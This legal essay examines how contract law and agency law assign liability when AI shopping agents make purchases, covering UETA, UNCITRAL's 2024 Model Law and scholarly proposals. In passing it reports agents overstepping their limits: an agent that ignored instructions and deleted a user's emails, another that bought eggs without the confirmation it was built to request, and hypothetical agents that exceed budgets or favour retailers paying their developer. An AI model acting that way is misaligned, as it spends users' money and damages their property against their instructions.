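*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) argues that if people who acted through human agents could keep the profitable contracts and disown the rest, nobody could rely on an agent, and agents would become nearly useless. The same reasoning applies to software. If the camera buyer could cancel any purchase by showing that her agent had reasoned badly, she could keep the bargains and call the other purchases malfunctions. She chose to use the agent, while the seller has not seen her instructions and cannot inspect its reasoning.

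Lawyers who advise companies on shopping agents read UETA in much this way. Proskauer concludes that responsibility seems to default to the user, as the person who most immediately set the tool in motion. The firm tests that reading on some awkward examples:

- A user asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians Premium" dog food, and the tool orders 101 two-packs of food for Dalmatians.
- A user sets a limit of $100 for running shoes, and the tool buys a pair from Britain for £250.
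- A user wants a hotel room for a conference in lower Manhattan, and the tool books one in Queens because it is cheaper.

The hotel is the easiest case for the tool argument. The user asked only for a room in New York City, and a human assistant with no more information might have made the same choice. The shoes are harder, because the user gave a clear instruction and the tool ignored it. Between her and the shop, it still seems fair to make her pay, because the shop filled an ordinary order at its advertised price. The size of the dog food order might have given the shop a reason to check with the buyer.

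A user who is liable to the shop may have a claim against the developer, but in practice that claim may be worth little. Proskauer found that the terms for early AI devices generally disclaimed responsibility for what the products did and required users to indemnify the developer. A court might refuse to enforce such terms, for instance as unconscionable. Otherwise the user bears the loss, because the tool rule makes the user liable to the shop and the terms protect the developer.

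*From Chatbot to Checkout*, by the US think tank Future of Privacy Forum, is slightly more cautious, concluding that agents can "probably" enter into binding transactions for a user. Its main caveat is that UETA lets people undo certain errors, which gives companies a reason to ask for confirmation before a purchase. It also recommends protocols for telling sellers the limits of an agent's authority.

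Such protocols could change the argument about the shoes, because the case for protecting sellers is strongest when they cannot see the user's limits. If the shop's system receives a message that the agent may spend no more than $100, the shop can no longer claim that it had no way of knowing about the limit.

### DeMott and Mik on apparent authority

Agency law already covers agents who exceed limits that outsiders cannot see. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, an agent can bind a principal without permission if the other party reasonably believes the agent has authority and that belief is traceable to something the principal did.

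DeMott's earlier essay shows how the doctrine works through *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917). A record company sent singers on tour so that audiences could compare their live voices with the recordings. It had authorised its agent to hire them only on terms that tied their pay to each recital's revenue, but the agent promised them unconditional pay. The singers knew nothing of the restriction, which was unheard of in their trade, and the company was liable.

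In *CSX Transportation, Inc. v. Recovery Express, Inc.* (2006), a man agreed to buy old railcars for scrap using an email address that Recovery Express had given him, though he held no position in the company. His check bounced, and the seller sued Recovery Express. The court rejected the claim, reasoning that if an email address were enough to give someone authority, any employee "down to the night watchman" could bind a company as its president can.

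In her 2026 article, DeMott suggested that apparent authority could provide "anchor points for liability" when a person holds out a "non-person tool" in dealings with others. This approach is appealing because a business that presents a sales bot to the public could not escape the bot's promises by pointing to a secret instruction, just as Edison's company could not.

Mik agrees with most of the article but argues that apparent authority is redundant if the software is a tool, because its user is already responsible for what it does. Mik also argues that the doctrine fits badly, because it assumes that the customer perceives two entities, an agent and a principal. Mik doubts that anyone dealing with a shopping bot on Amazon's site would distinguish the bot from Amazon. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal likewise treated an airline's chatbot as part of its website. The doctrine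 would fit even less well if the software worked invisibly in the background, or if two AI agents dealt only with each other.

The point about two entities is persuasive for a seller's own bot but less so for a buyer's agent. A shop that receives an order through a well-known AI shopping service can easily see a customer and a separate service acting for her, and it may wonder how much the service is allowed to spend.

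Mik's claim of redundancy also needs qualifying, because apparent authority protects only a *reasonable* belief and so limits the principal's liability as well as extending it. Suppose a household's human assistant ordered 101 two-packs of dog food without permission. The shop would have to show that it reasonably believed the assistant had authority for so large an order. If software placed the same order, the tool rule would attribute it to the user without that inquiry, and she would have to rely on some other rule for protection.

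The user may find a defence in the objective test of assent or the law of mistake, both of which consider what the shop had reason to know. The results will often be the same as under agency law. But treating the agent as a tool can move the burden of proof from the shop to the user, because the shop would generally have to prove apparent authority, while the user would generally have to prove mistake.

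### How far software can limit an agent

Holding users responsible is easier to defend if they can control their agents. Desai, a law professor, and Riedl, a computer scientist, think that ordinary software engineering already provides a good deal of control. They agree that AI agents are tools and use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve. Fear of liability or lost pay helps keep a human agent within her authority, but software has no such fear, so something else has to restrain it.

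Much of the restraint comes from application programming interfaces, or APIs. An API specifies how one program must format a request to another and what kind of response it will receive. A language model by itself only produces text. To buy something, it typically has to produce a correctly formatted request, which other software sends to a shop's API, and the shop can refuse the request.

Desai and Riedl give the example of a customer, Marla, who asks her agent for the best phonograph under $500. The agent queries several shops, recommends a model at $399 and waits for her approval. It then sends her details to the shop's API, which calls the bank's API to obtain payment. If Marla has asked her bank to report any transaction over $250, she gets an alert. She can also contest the charge afterwards.

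In the second example, Marla asks an agent to acquire any references to an obscure theory but forgets to set a limit. The agent finds a rare book whose price has reached $24 million because two sellers' pricing programs have been raising their prices in response to each other. (A book about flies reached roughly that price on Amazon in 2011.) The agent tries to buy the rare book, but the card company declines the purchase because the price exceeds Marla's credit limit.

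This answers the fear of ruinous orders well, but it helps less with ordinary mistakes, since an order for a $4,000 book might well have gone through. Desai and Riedl mention a reporter whose OpenAI agent spent $31.43, including delivery, on a dozen eggs without consulting him, although its maker had designed it to ask before any significant action. He learned of the purchase from his credit card company.

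Payment controls also check only money, so no bank would notice that the camera buyer's agent had given up her right of return. A customer who successfully disputes a card charge gets her payment back but may still owe the seller under the contract.

Desai and Riedl also rely on alignment training, in which developers adjust a model so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. They call it a strong barrier to rogue agents, but some of their own evidence is less reassuring. OpenClaw, an agent that can run any command on its user's computer, ignored a security researcher's instructions and deleted her emails. Desai and Riedl point out that such an agent still has to meet the login requirements of outside services. Those requirements hinder impostors, but an agent that already has its user's passwords can often log in as the user would.

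Desai and Riedl acknowledge a larger gap concerning loyalty. Suppose Marla sets a $450 limit for a phonograph and her agent buys one for $350, although another shop sells the identical model for $300. The agent might have chosen the more expensive shop because of that shop's stand against animal cruelty, or because the agent's developer earns a commission there. The purchase is within Marla's limit, so it triggers no alarm. They propose training agents to avoid such conflicts of interest and having them explain a planned purchase before making it. An explanation would give Marla the chance to object, but she would have to read it, and she presumably delegated the errand to save time.

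### The objection from foresight

Critics of the tool argument doubt that people should answer for results they could not have foreseen. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes agents' decisions as "neither explicitly programmed nor entirely foreseeable". Herbosch, in *Liability for AI Agents*, makes a similar point about developers and deployers in tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. *Acting with AI* (2026), also on torts, separates cases in which a person merely uses the system as a tool from those in which the two plan together or the system deviates on its own. It leaves the pure tool cases to ordinary product law and proposes different treatment for the others.

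Defenders of the tool argument can reply that the user did foresee the kind of thing that happened. She knew the agent would choose among products and deal with strangers, and she delegated the task because she did not want to make each choice herself. Contract law has never required people to predict every detail of what they authorise. Desai and Riedl note that a principal who gives a human agent wide discretion may regret it, but the agent's reasonable acts still bind her.

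A human agent's discretion is limited to "reasonable" choices, and the tool rule has no equivalent limit. That discretion is wide enough to cover the dull hotel in Queens, but probably not shoes at more than twice the budget. Anyone who justifies binding the user by comparing the two kinds of delegation should probably also accept some outer limit, whether from agency law or general contract law.

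The other half of the reply is that a user can limit her agent by setting a budget, naming acceptable shops or requiring confirmation for each purchase, or can decide not to use an agent at all. This is true, but the agent's developer also gives it instructions. Lee, in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that developers keep a persistent and largely hidden influence over what an agent does, even while it purports to act for its user. The Regulatory Review gives the example of a shopping agent whose system instructions make it favour retailers who share revenue with its developer. The user never sees those instructions, so she can hardly forbid the agent to follow them.

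The tool argument still holds for an ordinary shop. The shop did not write the hidden instructions either, and the user's complaint is against the developer. Some shops, however, pay for the influence. Desai and Riedl mention Daydream, an AI shopping service that receives a 20% commission for driving sales. The reason for protecting a retailer at the user's expense is that the retailer is a stranger who could not know the origins of the order. That reason is much weaker if the retailer paid for the agent's preference and the agent then accepted a poor bargain from it.

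## The view that the statutes settled validity and little else

The tool argument relies on agency law, official comments and some policy in addition to what legislators enacted in the 1990s. On a more modest reading, those legislators settled only whether a contract fails merely because a machine made it, and deliberately left other questions to existing law. In the camera example, the contract is valid even though no person approved it. Courts would apply the ordinary law of contract and mistake to decide whether the buyer gave up her right of return and whether she can escape the contract if her agent made an error.

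### UETA as a "minimalist" act

The best evidence for this reading is UETA's prefatory note, in which the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote that the act is "NOT a general contracting statute". The drafters called their approach "minimalist and procedural". They thought existing law would work well enough for electronic dealings once legislatures removed the rules that favored paper.

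Their main example of such a rule concerned paper checks, not software. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston had found more than 2,500 state laws that required people to keep their cancelled checks. As long as customers had to store the paper, banks could not handle checks purely electronically. UETA lets an electronic copy satisfy those laws, but people must still keep a record. Its rules on electronic agents work similarly, in that they remove an objection to using a machine to make contracts and leave the rest of contract law as it was.

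The drafters named four matters they were leaving to other law: the meaning of "sign", the way people display and send information, attribution, and mistake. Section 3(d) of the enacted text provides more generally that a transaction under the act is also subject to "other applicable substantive law".

The drafters seem to have chosen to settle little beyond validity, because they were strict about uncertainty elsewhere. They wrote that it would be "unacceptable" to let judges work out which transactions the act covered. When a task force reported on possible exclusions, they considered areas such as real estate, trusts and powers of attorney, and decided that no further exclusions were justified. They insisted that the act's scope be clear, but accepted that contract law might give an uncertain answer in the cases it covered.

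One sentence in the note seems to conflict with this view. The drafters wrote that a machine's actions "will bind the user" only a paragraph after leaving attribution to law outside the act. They presumably saw no conflict between the two. The sentence is most likely about the missing human review, since it goes on to say that the result is the same whether or not a person reviewed the transaction. On this reading, the user can't escape being bound merely because nobody checked the order, but she keeps any defence she would have had if she had placed it herself.

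On that interpretation, the sentence is a validity rule, worded rather strongly. But the official comments on tools show that the drafters had a view on who should normally pay. The modest reading therefore describes what the legislatures enacted better than what the drafters believed.

### What UNCITRAL added in 2024

If the early statutes settled only validity, later drafters who knew about machine learning should have been able to say what was missing, and UNCITRAL had the opportunity to do so. In 2018 the Czech government proposed that UNCITRAL's secretariat monitor the law on AI and on "smart contracts", which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically. A working group then spent three sessions on automated contracting in 2022 and 2023. The commission adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting by consensus on 11 July 2024, and in December the UN General Assembly (2024)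 recommended it, without a vote, to all states.

UNCITRAL (2025) published the ten articles with a guide for legislatures. The guide explains that an AI system's output can be hard to account for and hard to trace to the will of a particular party, which had made people doubt whether contract law could handle such output. UNCITRAL assumed that existing law could apply to automated contracts, so it added provisions where it saw an obstacle or a particularly important problem, rather than writing a complete code. UETA had started from a similar premise a quarter of a century earlier, but UNCITRAL's drafters had seen the technology.

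**Article 1** defines an automated system as a computer system that can act "without the necessary review or intervention of a natural person". Because of the word "necessary", supervision alone does not put a system outside the law. The definition covers both deterministic and non-deterministic systems. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input, while the output of a non-deterministic system falls within a range of probabilities and may be impossible to predict in a particular case.

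The Model Law is clearer than UETA, whose drafters discussed learning machines only in a comment. But its distinction between deterministic and non-deterministic systems doesn't quite match the one between preset programs and learned agents. Kerr's program for Friday evenings picked its romantic comedy at random, which makes it non-deterministic even though a programmer had fixed every step. A trained model that always chose its most probable output could be deterministic, yet its user might have no idea what it would buy. The mismatch does little harm because the Model Law applies the same rules to both kinds of system.

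UNCITRAL also avoided the terms "artificial intelligence" and "autonomous" in the text. It thought "autonomous" might suggest a machine with a will of its own.

**Article 5** is the validity rule. A court may not deny effect to a contract on the sole ground that no person reviewed or intervened in the actions that formed it. The same protection covers individual actions during the life of a contract, for example when an insurer's system rejects a claim. (Article 6 extends similar protection to terms written in computer code and to terms that depend on changing data, such as a market price.)

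An optional paragraph in article 5 protects contracts that people made but machines perform. Some delegates wanted it for smart contracts. Others thought that enacting it might imply that such contracts had been invalid, although businesses had used automation to perform contracts for years. Even a validity rule can create doubt where none existed, which is one reason for drafters to use such rules sparingly.

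Article 7 attributes a system's action by whatever procedure the parties have agreed on. If they have not agreed on one, the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". A court may not refuse to attribute an action to that person solely because the outcome was unexpected.

UNCITRAL later replaced the programming test in its 1996 Model Law with a test based on use, because it recognised that people use systems that third parties run and over which they have limited control.

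It can still be unclear who the user is. Some delegates wanted the article to name the person with the strongest link to the action, but others were wary of introducing a new legal concept, so the idea went into the guide with a list of relevant factors, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. In the camera example, the buyer deployed the agent and receives the camera, while the developer controls most of the settings. A court would probably treat the buyer as the user, even if she did not know about the agent's individual steps.

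UNCITRAL described automated systems as tools without independent will or legal personality, so it agreed with the tool argument's defenders on attribution. But it did not accept that attribution settles the dispute. Under the last paragraph of article 7, other law governs the consequences of attributing an action. The offer to waive the right of return is the buyer's offer, and a court must then decide its effect under contract law.

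The commission also considered a separate article on state of mind and deleted it. Contract law sometimes depends on what a party knew or intended, and the working group had discussed determining this from the system's design and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation. UETA's comments had taken much the same approach. UNCITRAL's *Report of the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law* (2024) records the objections raised at the session that the parties were unlikely to have information about the design, particularly if a third party operated the system, and that courts were better placed to identify the relevant facts in each case.

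Those objections would have had less force against Automaker, which chose its own ordering parameters. By 2024 the parties no longer did the programming, and UNCITRAL preferred having no theory of machine intention to having one that depended on their doing it.

Articles 9 and 10 mostly leave other law in place. Under article 9, the Model Law does not affect any duty to disclose information about an automated system. UNCITRAL had considered writing such a duty itself. Delegates mentioned examples such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine, identifying who deployed it, and providing its operation logs. UNCITRAL decided against the duty because it did not want separate contract laws for people and machines.

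Under article 10, a party cannot excuse a breach of the law solely on the ground that it used an automated system. A shop whose pricing software breaks a consumer protection rule is in the same position as a shop whose manager breaks it. The working group first considered requiring the system's operator to ensure compliance, but dropped the idea once it recognised that the operator might not be a party to the contract.

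### The optional rule on unexpected actions

Article 8 is the only provision that relieves a user of something her system did. It prevents the other party from relying on an action if two conditions hold:

1. The party whose system acted could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

The parties can agree to exclude the rule. It covers programming errors, transmission errors, outside interference, and systems that worked as designed but produced unexpected results. The last case matters most for learned agents, because there may be no defect to find.

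In the earlier example, an agent ordered running shoes from Britain for £250, although its user had set a limit of $100. She could not reasonably have expected the purchase, so she probably meets the first condition. But an ordinary shop that knew nothing of her limit would have no reason to suspect a problem, and could hold her to the sale. If the agent had sent the limit with the order, the second condition would probably be met as well, and the shop could not rely on the order.

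UNCITRAL explained that article 8 could defeat a particular term as well as a whole contract. If the seller should have realised that the camera buyer did not expect to waive her right of return, she could keep both the camera and that right. That would be a fairly precise remedy, since a successful plea of mistake usually undoes the whole contract. Article 8 has no rule on whether she would have to give back the spare battery.

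Article 8 would add less for an American court than it first appears to, because the general law of mistake already helps a party whose error the other side had reason to know of. Article 8 omits that law's requirement that the mistake be important, although the guide describes unexpected actions as those that would have led the party to refuse the contract or insist on fundamentally different terms. The article does not assign the burden of proof, and it leaves existing rules on mistake in force.

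The commission disagreed about article 8 more sharply than about the rest of the text. According to UNCITRAL, some delegates wanted to delete it because they thought it was unworkable and threatened basic principles of contract law. They pointed out that it came from a dissenting opinion in *B2C2 v Quoine*, a Singapore case about trading programs. They also argued that businesses normally deal with unexpected actions by agreement, so the rule would add little. Other delegates thought it would make the law more certain and give people more confidence in automated systems.

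Even the supporters had trouble with the wording, because it is hard to say what a party expected when its machine was dealing with another machine. People generally have expectations about what they will gain from a contract, but few about each message a system sends. Delegates suggested asking what a party could "foresee", or requiring a significant departure from what it expected. The commission kept the word "expected" and agreed that courts should judge reasonable expectations objectively, in light of all the circumstances.

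It then made the article optional, because its principle was "still not accepted in various jurisdictions". The text prints the article in square brackets, with a footnote for states that want a specific rule. One delegate said that the choice depended on how a state wanted to allocate risk.

Another proposal had been to replace article 8 with a statement that surprise alone does not defeat attribution. The commission adopted that statement too, but placed it in article 7, which is not optional. A legislature can therefore enact the rule that attributes a surprising action to the user and omit article 8, which sometimes releases her from it. She could still rely on the general law of mistake, as she could under UETA. But the uneven treatment shows that the delegates could agree on whose action it was, while many were unwilling to say when that person should escape the result.

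There was also an objection of principle. UNCITRAL normally tries to apply the same contract law whatever medium people use, and it conceded that article 8 departs from this. If a human assistant had waived the camera buyer's right of return, the buyer could not have used the article and would have had to argue about the assistant's authority. A special rule for machines may still be justified, because a human assistant's authority has limits and treating software as a tool sets none. But the rule creates the double system that UNCITRAL wanted to avoid.

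### Enactment and the European discussion

States have been slow to take up the Model Law on Automated Contracting. UNCITRAL (2026) keeps an overview of the countries that have enacted its texts. The version of 1 September 2026 has no column for this Model Law and so shows no enactments, though a country could have enacted the text without appearing there. The newest model law in the overview dates from 2022.

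By comparison, more than 90 states had enacted the 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce by the time UNCITRAL adopted its successor. States had had almost thirty years to enact the older text, so the comparison is weak evidence about the new one's prospects. The need was also more obvious in 1996, when a law requiring a signed paper document could stop an electronic deal. A country that already accepts contracts made by machines can leave the newer questions to its judges without immediate difficulty.

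The Commonwealth, an association of mostly former British territories, has tried to make adoption easier. In September 2025 it approved a Model Law on Digital Trade, which replaces a 2002 text and combines the later UNCITRAL instruments, including the one on automated contracting. Slaw reports that the Commonwealth's secretariat hopes to help member states implement it, but that Canada has adopted none of UNCITRAL's model laws since the first. Viet Nam coordinated the General Assembly resolution supporting the new text, according to the Vietnamese broadcaster VOV World, but this diplomatic support does not enact the law at home.

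The European Union has had the most extensive public discussion of whether to use the Model Law. MediaLaws' *Automated Contracting in Europe*, on a January 2025 colloquium in Münster, described the European Commission as undecided about whether to regulate automated contracting and, if so, whether to follow UNCITRAL's text or add to it. In August, Bertuzzi's *EU Commission seeks to address legal uncertainty of AI-driven automated contracts* (2025) reported on a discussion paper in which the Commission warned of autonomous systems and unintended outcomes. The paper's options included bringing the Model Law into EU law and issuing non-binding recommendations or voluntary contract terms. An external study due in 2026 was to guide any further steps.

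The paper was for a meeting on 16 October 2025 of the High-Level Forum on Justice for Growth, an informal gathering of policymakers and industry groups. The participants preferred the non-binding options. They wanted less legal uncertainty but no new compliance burden on businesses. According to the forum's report, as summarised in MLex's *EU interested in automated contracting but new regulation unlikely, report shows* (2025), there was "regulatory fatigue" among member states and legislation was unlikely in the short term.

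The Commission has since followed that preference. According to the European Commission's *Innovative technologies and data in contracts*, an expert group on AI contracting began work in July 2026. The group is helping to develop model contract terms and guidance for users on choosing an AI contracting system, and the Commission has scheduled public webinars on both for 9 and 10 December 2026. The Commission also lists a study of "AI enabled autonomous contracting" dated 18 November 2025, which may be the one Bertuzzi expected in 2026.

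Model terms suit two companies that negotiate a framework before their systems start trading. They would be less useful to a shopper whose agent buys from an unfamiliar shop, unless the shop or a platform had adopted them. In a commentary on EU consumer law and the Digital Fairness Act proposal, the law firm Freshfields notes that automated contracting may produce more contracts that the user's consent does not cover, and that some traders might respond by blocking automated tools or demanding explicit consent.

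### Foresight or failure to decide

Kern, in *From Code to Consent*, writes that UNCITRAL's earlier texts "fall short on AI's autonomy" and that the new Model Law is meant to fill the gap. It does so for coverage and attribution. On the harder question of when a user may escape a surprising result, UNCITRAL offered a rule that is optional for states, and the European Commission has so far preferred guidance to legislation. Leaving that question open in 1999 may turn out to have been wise, or it may have been the first of many postponements.

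The strongest case for the statutes' foresight is their treatment of attribution. UNCITRAL adopted a programming test early, but had to rework it when people began to use systems that others had built. UETA's looser wording, "the act of the person", still works for an agent that someone else trained. UNCITRAL's more definite rule aged worse because it was tied to the way businesses used computers at the time.

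The dispute over article 8 also makes it harder to blame the American commissioners for leaving an agent's unexpected actions to the law of mistake in 1999. UNCITRAL's delegates had working AI systems to consider and still could not agree. The comparison only partly excuses the commissioners, because UNCITRAL had to satisfy dozens of states with different legal traditions, whereas the commissioners were writing for states that mostly share a common law of contract. The commissioners also managed to write a more definite rule in UCITA.

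At UNCITRAL, opponents of article 8 conceded that more research could be done on how existing law handles unexpected actions, and mentioned rules on hardship and on contracts that depend on chance. The commission adopted the text at the same session, without waiting for that research. Making the article optional kept the consensus but gave up some of the harmonisation that a model law is supposed to bring. A seller trading across borders may find that a surprised buyer has a special defence in one country but only the local law of mistake in another.

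How sensible it was to leave a question open depends largely on the law that had to answer it. For mistakes, that law had a workable test, based on what the other side had reason to know, and article 8 closely resembles it. By contrast, UETA's drafters did not include the relationship between a user and the company that trained her agent among the matters they were leaving to other law, and in 1999 they had little reason to think about it. Section 3(d) allows other law to deal with that relationship, but this was probably not a deliberate choice. UNCITRAL did see the problem, but chose only to preserve any claim the user might have against the provider.

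Open questions also affect some people more than others. Companies that traded by EDI could settle them in an interchange agreement, and UNCITRAL's delegates made the same point about business contracts in 2024. A consumer whose agent buys from an unfamiliar shop has no such agreement, and a dispute over a £250 pair of shoes will rarely reach a court whose ruling binds others. The gaps are therefore likely to last longest for the parties least able to fill them. UNCITRAL observed that automated contracting was still used mainly for routine, low-risk transactions and for dealings under an agreed framework, but it expected AI systems to negotiate more complicated terms between parties without one.

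## The view that learned agents need rules of their own

Before the American drafting committees had finished, some lawyers doubted that existing contract law could resolve the questions the statutes would leave to it. They thought contract law could handle a program that followed its owner's instructions, but would have more difficulty with one that devised its own. Later critics make much the same argument about AI agents but disagree about the remedy. Some would apply to AI agents the limits that agency law puts on a human agent's power, and others would give legal status to the machine or to a company it runs.

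### The search for somebody's intention

In 1996, Allen and Widdison tested contract law on a hypothetical widget merchant whose computer learns. A buyer who has never dealt with the merchant asks the computer for a price. The computer calculates one with a formula it developed itself, and the buyer orders at that price. The computer accepts the order, arranges delivery and debits the buyer's bank account, and the merchant never finds out about the sale.

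A court would probably treat the buyer's order as the offer, so the difficulty is deciding whose intention the acceptance expresses. It can't be the computer's, because a computer can't be a party to a contract. It is also awkward to say that the merchant intended a sale she has never heard of. The remaining possibility is that the program contains her intention.

Allen and Widdison thought this last answer was good enough for a preset program. If a merchant tells her computer to accept any offer above a certain price, and only she can change that price, she has made the decision herself. But the widget computer rewrites its program as it trades. They concluded that such a program could hardly express human intention, and that a court applying the traditional doctrine strictly would have to refuse to enforce the sale.

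They thought this would be a bad result, since both sides might be happy with the price and the buyer might not know that the computer was autonomous. Section 14 of UETA later removed the risk that such a sale would fail merely because no human knew about it.

Allen and Widdison also criticised the opposite solution, pretending that everything the computer sends comes directly from its owner, as "unnecessarily harsh". A computer can produce a vast range of messages, and they doubted that an owner should answer for a very unlikely one just because it was theoretically possible. They accepted that the owner can usually control the risk best. But when the other party should realise that something has gone wrong, it can avoid the loss more easily. If a vending machine drops two drinks for the price of one, for example, the customer can hardly claim that the owner has changed his mind about the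 price.

UETA largely avoids this problem, because attribution under section 9 doesn't settle a message's legal effect, and a court could treat the second drink as a mistake. The criticism is stronger against the view that calling the agent a tool settles the whole dispute.

For the short term, Allen and Widdison favoured relaxing the requirement of intention. A person who signs a contract without reading it is normally bound by it, and they thought a trader's general willingness to accept her computer's agreements could bind her in the same way. They admitted this stretched the analogy, because someone who signs an unread contract at least knows she is making one.

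The purpose of contract law can also justify enforcement. If that purpose is to protect people's ability to pursue reasonable goals through reliable arrangements, a court has good reason to enforce the widget sale even if no one intended that exact price. This argument is weaker for a bargain that no reasonable user would have wanted.

In an online newsletter, Hoffman describes a much more sceptical argument by Toomey. On this view, the usual reasons for enforcing contracts all refer to people's mental states, so they don't apply to agreements that language models make. The objective test of assent doesn't help if nobody agreed to anything, because its purpose is to provide evidence of what people really agreed.

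This argument seems too strong when one side is human. A shopkeeper who packs and ships a camera has relied on the order, even if nobody at the other end thought about its terms. The argument is more troubling when two language models deal with each other and neither user has yet acted in response.

### Kerr's objection to automatic attribution

Kerr distinguished two ways an agent might surprise its user. The first is an ordinary malfunction. He cited a 1986 estimate that a program with a million lines of code would still contain about 2,000 faults after testing and would fail about 200 times a year.

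The second involves no bug in the program. Kerr imagined a manufacturer's "super-agent" that tracks the stock of parts and how fast the factory uses them, and bids for more. It bids more urgently when stock is low, but it also has instructions to save warehouse space and to prefer certain suppliers. With enough competing priorities, it will occasionally make decisions that are "perfectly logical though completely unintended by its users".

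Kerr described Tete-a-Tete, an MIT Media Lab program that could already bargain over warranties, delivery times, loan options and return policies as well as price. People in 1999 could therefore reasonably imagine an agent giving up its user's right of return.

Kerr read section 9 of UETA as making the user responsible for both kinds of surprise. He was particularly worried about a third party who quickly accepts an absurd offer, knowing that the user would never have agreed to it. The law of mistake would normally protect the user. But Kerr argued that if the law treats the computer's offer as the user's own act, she has made no mistake, and a court can recognise the error only if it treats the computer as an intermediary.

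That fear seems exaggerated. A seller who types $10 for $1,000 has acted for herself and still made a mistake, so the law doesn't need a second actor before it can find one. Kerr's argument has more force for the super-agent, because neither the user nor the software has made a slip in the usual sense. (Article 8 of the 2024 Model Law covers such cases, but only in states that choose to adopt it.)

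He also predicted that merchants would hesitate to use autonomous agents with unlimited power to bind them. There is little sign of this hesitation so far. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) write in *Law at the Speed of AI* that businesses' use of AI agents continues to expand, although they think the law has failed to keep up.

### Agency law without personhood

Kerr thought legislators had accepted a false choice between treating software as a person and treating it as nothing. He proposed borrowing the part of agency law that governs when an agent's acts bind the principal to outsiders. He would leave out the duties that principals and agents owe each other, since software can't owe duties or be owed them.

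The law already lets some people without full legal capacity act as agents. A child who could not make a particular contract for herself may still make it as an adult's agent, because the capacity and intention that matter are the adult's. Software is a harder case because, unlike a child, it is not a legal person. Kerr therefore wanted legislation that would deem an electronic device to be an agent for the limited purpose of making contracts.

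The user would then be responsible for what she had actually authorised and for anything within the agent's apparent authority. Any other contract the agent made would bind her only if she later ratified it, that is, chose to adopt it.

Sartor (2018) argues in *Contracts in the Infosphere* for treating autonomous agents in this way because their users delegate to them the decisions about whether to contract, with whom and on what terms. Sartor concludes that the agents really author the contracts. That claim is debatable, but agency law has for centuries covered people who delegate such decisions to someone else.

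Scholz's *Algorithmic Contracts* (2017) uses agency for almost the opposite purpose to Kerr's. Scholz would treat some algorithms as "constructive agents", so that a company could be said to have authorised or ratified the contracts they formed. This would give courts a reason to enforce many contracts even when nobody can fully explain the system that formed them, whereas Kerr mainly wanted a reason to release the user from some of them. The two uses are consistent, but a legislature does not decide how far an agent's authority extends merely by adopting the label "agent".

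In a 2009 article, Chopra and White proposed solving the contracting problem through "an agency analysis". Their book *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) goes further and argues for legal personhood, which the agency analysis does not require.

At least one statute from the period may have adopted an authority rule. Australia's Electronic Transactions Act 1999 attributes a message to its supposed sender if it was sent with that person's authority. Kerr noted that the government's expert group had rejected UNCITRAL's clause about systems programmed to operate automatically. He thought the Australian wording might limit a user's responsibility for her software, but wasn't sure it covered software at all.

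Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* states that under European law, an AI agent has no will of its own, but its acceptance of an offer binds the principal only if the agent had actual or apparent authority.

DeMott's warning about borrowing selectively from agency law applies to all these proposals, and "authority" is a good example. Courts interpret a principal's instructions to a human agent partly by asking what the agent reasonably understood them to mean. Kerr thought this unnecessary for electronic devices because they were programmed, "for the moment, at least", and their instructions would not be ambiguous.

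That assumption is now outdated. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) considers a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. It is unclear whether the agent may use any platform, when it must ask for consent, or whether it may delegate work to other agents. Kerr himself foresaw some of these problems, asking whether an agent with authority to buy shares could open a line of credit to pay for them, and what would happen if it chose an illegitimate lender.

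Even a plain spending limit needs some interpretation. An agent told to spend up to $500 might find a $490 computer that costs $515 with delivery. A court applying an authority rule would have to decide whether the limit included delivery, while under the tool rule it could usually ignore the question.

### A $5,000 order on a $500 limit

Suppose a user tells her agent to buy a computer for up to $500, and it orders a $5,000 workstation. The shop doesn't know about the limit and delivers the machine. She wants to return it, but it is now worth only $4,000 because somebody has opened the box. Leaving aside delivery costs and any right to a refund, the parties are arguing over the $1,000 loss in value. If the agent had instead spent the $5,000 on non-refundable flights that she couldn't use, they might be arguing over the full amount.

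Under the tool rule, the order is hers and she owes $5,000. She can sell the workstation for $4,000, losing $1,000. She may have a claim against the agent's developer, but the terms of service probably limit it.

Under the authority rule, a court would first find that the agent had no actual authority to spend $5,000. The court couldn't reduce the price to $500, since the shop never agreed to sell a workstation for that. The result would depend on whether the shop could prove apparent authority.

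If she had linked the agent to her account with the shop and had paid for several similar orders, the shop would have a good case, and she would again lose $1,000. If the shop had only the agent's message to rely on, its claim would probably fail, because an agent can't create authority by claiming to have it. The shop would then refund the price, resell the workstation for $4,000 and bear the loss.

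| What the shop had to go on | Who probably loses $1,000 under the tool rule | Who probably loses $1,000 under the authority rule |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's order, with no sign of a limit | The user | The shop |
| The user's own conduct, which made a $5,000 order look normal | The user | The user |
| A message from the agent stating the $500 limit | The shop, through the law of mistake | The shop |

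The two rules therefore give different results mainly when an agent buys from a stranger and the order looks ordinary. This could be common, since people want agents to search unfamiliar shops.

The tool rule seems better here, as it did for the £250 running shoes, because the shop has filled an ordinary order. Kerr himself accepted that attribution gives users an incentive to program and monitor their agents carefully. The authority rule is more attractive for an odd order, like the one for 101 two-packs of dog food, but the law of mistake may already protect the user there.

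With a human agent, the shop would also have someone else to sue. A person who makes a contract in another's name generally implicitly promises that she has authority, and she must compensate the other party if she doesn't. Software cannot make that promise and has no money to pay compensation. An authority rule that doesn't make software a legal person therefore takes away the shop's claim against the user without giving it the claim against the agent that agency law normally provides.

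A user might also exploit the rule. Kerr found an example in Roman law, under which a slave was not a legal person but could make contracts for his master. The contract bound the other party, but it bound the master only if he had authorised it beforehand. A master could therefore send out a slave without approving any particular deal and then enforce only the deals that suited him. Kerr had no evidence that this was common, but thought modern legislators should avoid a rule that allowed it.

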